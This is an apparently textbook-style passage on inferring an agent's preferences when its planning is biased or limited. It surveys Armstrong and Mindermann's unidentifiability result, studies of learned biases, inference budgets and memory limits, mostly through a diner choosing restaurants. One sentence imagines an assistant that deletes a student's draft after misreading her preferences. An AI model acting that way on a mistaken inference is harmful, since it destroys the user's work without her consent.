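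Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study agents that randomize their choices, as in Thompson sampling, and try to recover the agent's current beliefs about the rewards rather than the true rewards. These can differ considerably if, for example, the diner's first meal at the better restaurant was bad and she never went back. Her low estimate of the restaurant explains her choices, but a friend recommending a restaurant needs to know how much she would actually enjoy it.

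In their basic model, the agent chooses arm $a$ with probability

$$q_a=v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\kappa}{\sigma_a}\right),$$

where $\mu_a$ is its estimate of the arm's reward, $\sigma_a$ is its uncertainty, $v$ is a known increasing function, and $\kappa$ is a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The observer can reverse $v$ to find $(\mu_a-\kappa)/\sigma_a$. In their Gaussian setting, the uncertainty depends on the prior and on how often the agent has pulled each arm, but not on the rewards, so an observer who knows the prior and the amount of noise in the rewards can calculate it. Subtracting one arm's estimate from another's removes $\kappa$ and leaves the difference that the agent believes in.

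For example, suppose the diner's uncertainty is 2 points for one restaurant and 3 for the other, and $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If she chooses the first restaurant 84% of the time, she must believe it is about 5 points better. At 99%, the difference is 11.6 points, and at 99.9% it is 15.5. Once she has nearly made up her mind, a tiny error in the observer's estimate of the probability greatly changes the inferred difference, so Petriconi and colleagues use only the rounds in which the chooser is still exploring.

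They require only that the agent behave approximately like their basic model, so the observer does not need to know the rule exactly. The error in the inferred beliefs then depends partly on how good the approximation is. But the observer also needs a good estimate of the probability of each choice, and the diner makes only one choice each evening. To estimate a probability of 84% with a standard error of 5 percentage points, the observer would need about 54 choices made with the same belief, but her belief normally changes after every meal.

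## Can the agent's approximation be inferred together with its preferences?

An observer who doesn't know how an agent plans could try to infer both its planning method and its preferences from its choices. In the chocolate example, the observer compared exact planning with a few shorter look-aheads, but someone had to choose those candidates in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that if the agent might plan in any way at all, its choices don't rule out any preferences.

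### Every preference fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann define a *planner* $p$ as any function that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy. The planner describes how the agent gets from what it wants to what it does, including its mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. In their setup, the observer already knows the whole policy, which is what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation would add no information.

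Every reward function can explain the policy $\pi$, because each can be paired with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives.

In the earlier two-evening problem, the diner tries the new restaurant and goes back to the old one only if the meal is bad. All of these explanations fit:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Good meals | She picks the plan that gives her the most of what she wants |
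| Bad meals | She picks the plan that gives her the least of what she wants |
| To follow this very plan, with one point for each step | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| To depart from this plan, with one point lost for each step that follows it | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 to her | She follows this plan whatever she wants |

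The explanations in the last three rows would work for any policy. Watching her in other cities would not help, because an observer could extend each explanation to cover what she does there. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about. An observer can settle most of those, apart from the scale and zero point of the rewards, by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments.

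An observer who knows nothing about someone's preferences cannot safely act for them. Suppose a friend has to order one of two dishes for the diner, and she might value each at anything from −1 to 1. Whichever dish he orders, she could value it at −1 and the other at 1. He can halve the largest expected loss by tossing a coin, but no method can guarantee a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that gives the same limit for MDPs. For any policy an assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible.

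### Why simplicity does not settle it

The strange explanations in the table look contrived, so we might hope that a preference for simple explanations would remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs both.

Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The last three explanations in the table consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they can't be much longer than that program. Suppose the policy takes 10,000 bits, and converting between the policy and a pair takes 100 bits in either direction. Every explanation then needs at least 9,900 bits, and the last three need at most 10,100. The explanation in which the diner wants bad meals is also only a few bits longer than the one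 in which she wants good ones, because it only reverses two signs.

These results leave a gap, because under the usual simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of 200 bits would be decisive. The length of the conversions also depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but choosing that language would require already knowing the right explanation.

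Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible explanation of a person's behavior is longer than a description of the behavior alone, so a preference for shorter explanations would count against it. A sensible explanation has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to say by how much. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and may change their minds when someone argues with them, so the explanation has to include judgments that are not in the behavior itself.

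This argument is weaker for the diner. If she plans exactly over a hundred evenings, the shortest description of her policy is probably a program that maximizes good meals. The strange explanations could use the same program, with all of it counted as the planner and none as preferences. They would be about as long as the sensible explanation, so favoring simplicity would not lead the observer away from the true one. But it also wouldn't show which part of the program describes what she wants.

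### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what reasonable planning looks like. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they cannot be learned from observation alone.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, spell out three assumptions that an observer could make:

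- The agent plans in the same way in similar tasks.
- The agent is close to optimal.
- The observer knows what the agent wants in some of the tasks.

Assuming that the agent plans in the same way across tasks is not enough by itself, however many tasks the observer sees, because a diner who always works against her own wishes also fits that assumption. Adding the assumption that the agent is close to optimal rules her out. So does adding the assumption that the observer knows the agent's preferences in some tasks. If the observer knows that a diner wanted good meals in one city and sees that she planned well to get them, it can expect her to pursue what she wants in the next city.

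### What the wrong planner costs

In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes that she discounts the future too steeply might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that inference might delete her draft so that she can enjoy writing it again.

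Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured such errors on simulated agents, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They changed one part of the Bellman equation at a time to produce eight kinds of agent. Some overestimated their control over random events, some were too optimistic, some were short-sighted, and some chose by softmax. The main test used 20 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions.

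Chan and colleagues scored inferences by *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the true reward function, so lower scores are better. An observer who makes no inference gives each of the 64 functions the same probability and has a log loss of 4.16. They found that treating a systematically biased agent as an optimal one with softmax noise can be worse than ignoring its behavior and keeping the prior.

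In one grid world, a short-sighted agent walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond its look-ahead. A softmax agent would take that route only if the small reward were not much worse than the large one, so an observer who assumes the agent is softmax infers that the two rewards are close in value or that the small one is better. A longer record of behavior would not correct this inference, because the agent would keep making the same planning error.

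The observer's model did not have to be exact. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength gave much better results than assuming softmax. Even an observer who assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, believing that the agent discounted steeply when it actually looked a fixed number of steps ahead, did better than one who assumed softmax.

Chan and colleagues were more surprised that biased agents could reveal more about their preferences than optimal ones, provided the observer had the right model of the agent. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge between two others, and the driver had one of four possible reward functions. A driver that looked seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer's log loss was 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 expected from random guessing. A driver that looked only three steps ahead left the road to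 overtake if it cared enough about speed. The log loss then fell to 0.690, equivalent to giving the true reward function a probability of about 50% instead of 25%.

Softmax noise can have the same effect. If a diner who knows both restaurants chooses by softmax with $\alpha=1$, she goes to the better one 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 95% when it is 3, so how often she goes there shows how much better it is. Chan and colleagues prove that there are problems of this kind in which optimal choices reveal nothing about the reward function and a softmax policy reveals it completely. But the observer has to know $\alpha$, and with real people the observer usually has to guess the kind of bias as well.

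### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

Shah and colleagues tested whether an observer could avoid this guess by learning the planner from data. They simulated six kinds of agent in 14-by-14 grid worlds, each with seven squares that held rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal, one was short-sighted, and two discounted future rewards hyperbolically. Another overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and the last underestimated it. They also simulated a noisy version of each, for twelve agents in total.

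The observer used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. It could adjust the network to fit the agent's planning, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the network's policy matched the agent's. In one method, the observer first trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others. In another, the observer knew none of the rewards and first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the network and rewards together to fit 8,000 policies.

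The score is how much true reward someone would collect by planning optimally for the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. These are averages over the agents in each group:

| How the observer models planning | Six agents without noise | Six noisy agents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on softmax agents | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
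| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network that starts near optimal and learns the planner with the rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact calculation that assumes an optimal agent | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the planner helps, but that replacing an exact calculation with an approximate network lowers performance by more than learning raises it. The table supports this only for the agents without noise. For those, the exact calculation does about nine points better than either learning method, even though most of the agents are not optimal. For noisy agents, the exact calculation does far worse, scoring only 8.7% on two of them. Averaged over all twelve agents, both learning methods do better than the exact calculation with the wrong planner.

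Their experiment also produced an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. When the observer learned the network and rewards together without first training the network on an optimal agent, the score fell to 2.6%. Yet this version predicted the agents' actions on new maps better than any other. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. The exact calculation predicted only 26%, partly because several actions are often equally good, but its inferred rewards scored 98%. How well a model predicts behavior may therefore be a poor guide to how well it infers what the agent wants.

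### Inferring how long an agent thinks

An observer has far less to learn if it knows the agent's planning method and only needs to find out how long the agent ran it. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat this amount of computation as a hidden *budget* $\beta$. The probability of an action is then

$$P(a\mid s)=\sum_\beta P(\beta\mid\eta)\,\pi(a\mid s;R,\beta),$$

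where $\pi(a\mid s;R,\beta)$ is what an agent with rewards $R$ does if it stops thinking after $\beta$ steps, and $\eta$ describes how often a particular agent has each budget. The observer looks for the $R$ and $\eta$ that best explain the actions.

Inferring the agent's computation budget along with its preferences need not take much longer than fitting a single budget. This works for any algorithm that improves its answer step by step and can stop at any time. An observer who runs such an algorithm for 100 steps also gets the answers for 1 to 99 steps. Value iteration is one example. It computes $V_1$, $V_2$ and so on in turn, so one run also gives the choices for every shorter look-ahead. But the observer still needs a new run for each reward function it considers.

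Softmax cannot represent this kind of limit, because it makes the probability of an action depend on the action's true value and not on how hard that value is to work out. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a maze that walks to an orange star although it could have reached a blue one. In another maze, the route to the orange star is just as short but harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star. The first choice shows that the agent prefers the orange star, so the second reveals the limit of its search.

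Jacob and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits, each worth an unknown amount. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The model recovered these search depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, while a softmax model predicted 20%. This was an easy test because the agents searched in exactly the way the model assumed. The researchers attribute the remaining prediction errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, but do not report how large those mistakes were.

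The method was also applied to people, in settings where the goal was already clear. In 46,994 rounds of one game, a speaker described a color so that a listener could pick it out from three. The budget was how many times the players reasoned about each other's reasoning. The model inferred that speakers went beyond the literal meaning of words only when the colors were hardest to tell apart, and that the least successful pairs never did. It identified the intended color about as accurately as a softmax model, with 84.0% against 83.9% when the players were grouped by skill.

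In chess, the inferred budget rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move, as one would expect if it measured thinking. The model predicted 44.2% of moves, slightly more than the 43.8% of a rival model that varied how much players relied on search. But Jacob and colleagues first learned how good each position was from about 6 million moves, then fitted the budgets to a smaller set. They assumed that everyone wanted to win, so the chess results don't show that the method can distinguish a weak player from one who doesn't mind losing.

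The framework of Jarrett and colleagues, which divides an agent into a rule for forming beliefs and a rule for acting on them, makes such choices explicit. The researcher fixes some of the agent's parameters and learns the rest. For example, she might fix what a doctor wants for patients, then learn how biased the doctor's beliefs are and how flexibly the doctor responds to them. The method returns the parameters that best match the observed behavior, so it will return an answer even if no setting of the parameters can reproduce how the real agent plans.

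### An agent that forgets

An agent with a bad memory can look as if it prefers to explore. In *More Than Irrational* (AAAI 2026), Zhu, Katt and Kaski simulated an agent in a T-shaped maze. It has to look at an object in a room at the bottom, then walk to whichever end of the crossbar has the same object. At every step, it forgets each stored observation of the object with probability $\theta$. The agent takes this forgetting into account and plans as well as it can.

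With perfect memory, the agent looks once and goes straight to the correct end. With $\theta=0.4$, it stays to collect several observations, because it has a 22% chance of remembering a single observation three steps later but a 52% chance of remembering at least one of three. With $\theta=0.7$, it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. With $\theta=1$, it doesn't look at all and picks an end at random. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude that the agents that linger or return like being in the room.

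Zhu and colleagues infer $\theta$ and the agent's current memories together. Their observer keeps a set of guesses about $\theta$ and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the agent remembers. After every action, it gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely. When the observer started with eleven equally likely values of $\theta$, its average error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps and was 0.009 after 100. In one run with a true value of 0.4, it took some time to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because the two values lead to similar behavior.

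They then trained an assistant that could remind the agent of what it had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell it where to go. The assistant mostly left agents with good memories alone and reminded moderately forgetful ones just before they had to turn. It gave direct instructions to agents that would have forgotten a reminder immediately.

The observer in these tests knows the maze, the reward and the form of the forgetting, and infers only one number. Zhu and colleagues therefore show that an observer can quickly recover a cognitive limit when the agent's preferences are known, but they do not infer the two together.

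### Predicting choices without preferences

An observer who only wants to predict what the agent will do next may not have to separate the agent's preferences from its planning. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents by short programs such as "patrol the grid clockwise". Its method, ROTE, uses a large language model to write many Python programs that might explain what an agent has done so far. It then weights each program by how well it predicts the agent's actions, favoring shorter ones.

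Each program predicts one action at a time, and ROTE allows for a small probability $\epsilon$ that the agent does something else. Suppose that in one program the diner follows win-stay lose-shift, and in another she always goes to the old restaurant. If the programs are equally long, $\epsilon=0.1$, and over ten evenings the first predicts correctly nine times and the second seven times, then the first is 81 times as probable as the second.

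With ROTE, the observer does not have to solve the agent's planning problem, which can be the most computationally demanding part of inverse planning. Writing the programs takes time at first, but running them afterwards takes little compute. Jha and colleagues report that ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than rival methods, including one based on inverse planning. In a grid world where agents move colored blocks, it predicted people's next actions about as well as other people did. However, the people being predicted had been asked to act out ten prepared scripts, which suits a method that looks for scripts.

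ROTE does not infer what the agent wants. A program that sends the diner back after a good meal could describe either someone who loves the food or someone who dislikes deciding. The program also can't be used to predict what she would do if she had only one evening left, unless it includes the number of evenings. Jha and colleagues found that their programs still worked better than the alternatives when an agent moved to a new map, though less well than on the original one.

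### Telling short sight from dislike

To recover preferences as well, an experimenter can vary something that affects planning but not what the agent wants, such as the number of remaining choices, as in the horizon task.

Suppose two diners choose each evening between an old restaurant, which serves good meals at a known rate $c$, and a new one, for whose rate both have a uniform prior. One diner considers only that evening's meal. The other plans exactly but dislikes unfamiliar places, and loses 0.116 of a good meal's value every time she eats at the new restaurant. With four evenings left and $c=0.55$, both go to the old restaurant, although a diner who planned exactly and had no such dislike would try the new one.

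The effect of the dislike is easy to calculate. Taking $d$ from the value of every meal at the new restaurant has the same effect on her choices as adding $d$ to every meal at the old one. Her threshold for trying the new restaurant therefore falls by exactly $d$, whatever the horizon. Using the thresholds computed earlier for one and four choices, the diner tries the new restaurant first if $c$ is below these values:

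| Diner | One evening left | Four evenings left | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans exactly, no dislike | 0.500 | 0.616 | 0.116 |
| Looks one evening ahead, no dislike | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Plans exactly, dislike of 0.116 | 0.384 | 0.500 | 0.116 |
| Looks one evening ahead, dislike of 0.116 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0 |

With four evenings left, the short-sighted diner and the one who dislikes new places have the same threshold, so no value of $c$ can distinguish them on the first evening. With one evening left and $c$ between 0.384 and 0.500, the short-sighted diner tries the new restaurant and the other does not. Planning makes no difference on the last evening, so the one-evening threshold measures the dislike alone. The increase in a diner's threshold from one evening left to four measures how far ahead the diner looks. It would be 0.056 for a diner who looked two evenings ahead and 0.091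 for one who looked three.

When choices are noisy, it takes several of them to tell the two diners apart. With softmax noise and $\alpha=20$, the short-sighted diner tries the new restaurant 73% of the time at $c=0.45$, and the other diner 21%. If someone tries the new restaurant in four of five such games, with a different new restaurant each time, she is 49 times as likely to be the short-sighted diner as the other, assuming the two were equally likely at first.

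This design does not separate dislike from pessimism. Suppose a third diner has nothing against new places but expects only 38.4% of their meals to be good, and her prior carries as much weight as the uniform one. If she plans exactly, her thresholds are 0.384 with one evening left and 0.503 with four, almost the same as those of the exact planner who dislikes new places. The experimenter could tell the two apart by giving each of them 20 meals at the new restaurant, 10 of them good. The pessimist's one-evening threshold would rise to 0.489, but the other diner's would stay at 0.384, because the meals would correct the pessimist's belief without changing the other diner's dislike.

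Tasks with known rewards offer another way to find out how someone plans. An experimenter can pay for every success in a bandit game, use those games to estimate the player's look-ahead, and then use that estimate to interpret her choices among restaurants. This method scored 89.5% in Shah and colleagues' simulations. It assumes that the player mainly wants the money and that she plans her dinners the same way she plays the game. Shah and colleagues call the second assumption strong, since people may have different habits and biases in different kinds of task.

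The experimenter can also record what the player looks at. If the screen hides the number of remaining choices until she clicks, and she never clicks, her choices can't depend on that number. A player who clicks may still ignore what she reads, so this test is better at ruling out long-range planning than at confirming it.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which such evidence would decide between opposite preferences. Alice has a full house and loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money, have considered only the cards, and expect to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will. Her call fits both explanations equally well. But if she never paid attention to how Bob was playing, she had no reason to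 think he would win, so she should have folded if she wanted to lose to him.

An observer who could inspect Alice's reasoning would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behavior, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the observer knows what each part of her reasoning refers to. Variable names may provide a clue in a computer program, but a brain has no such labels.
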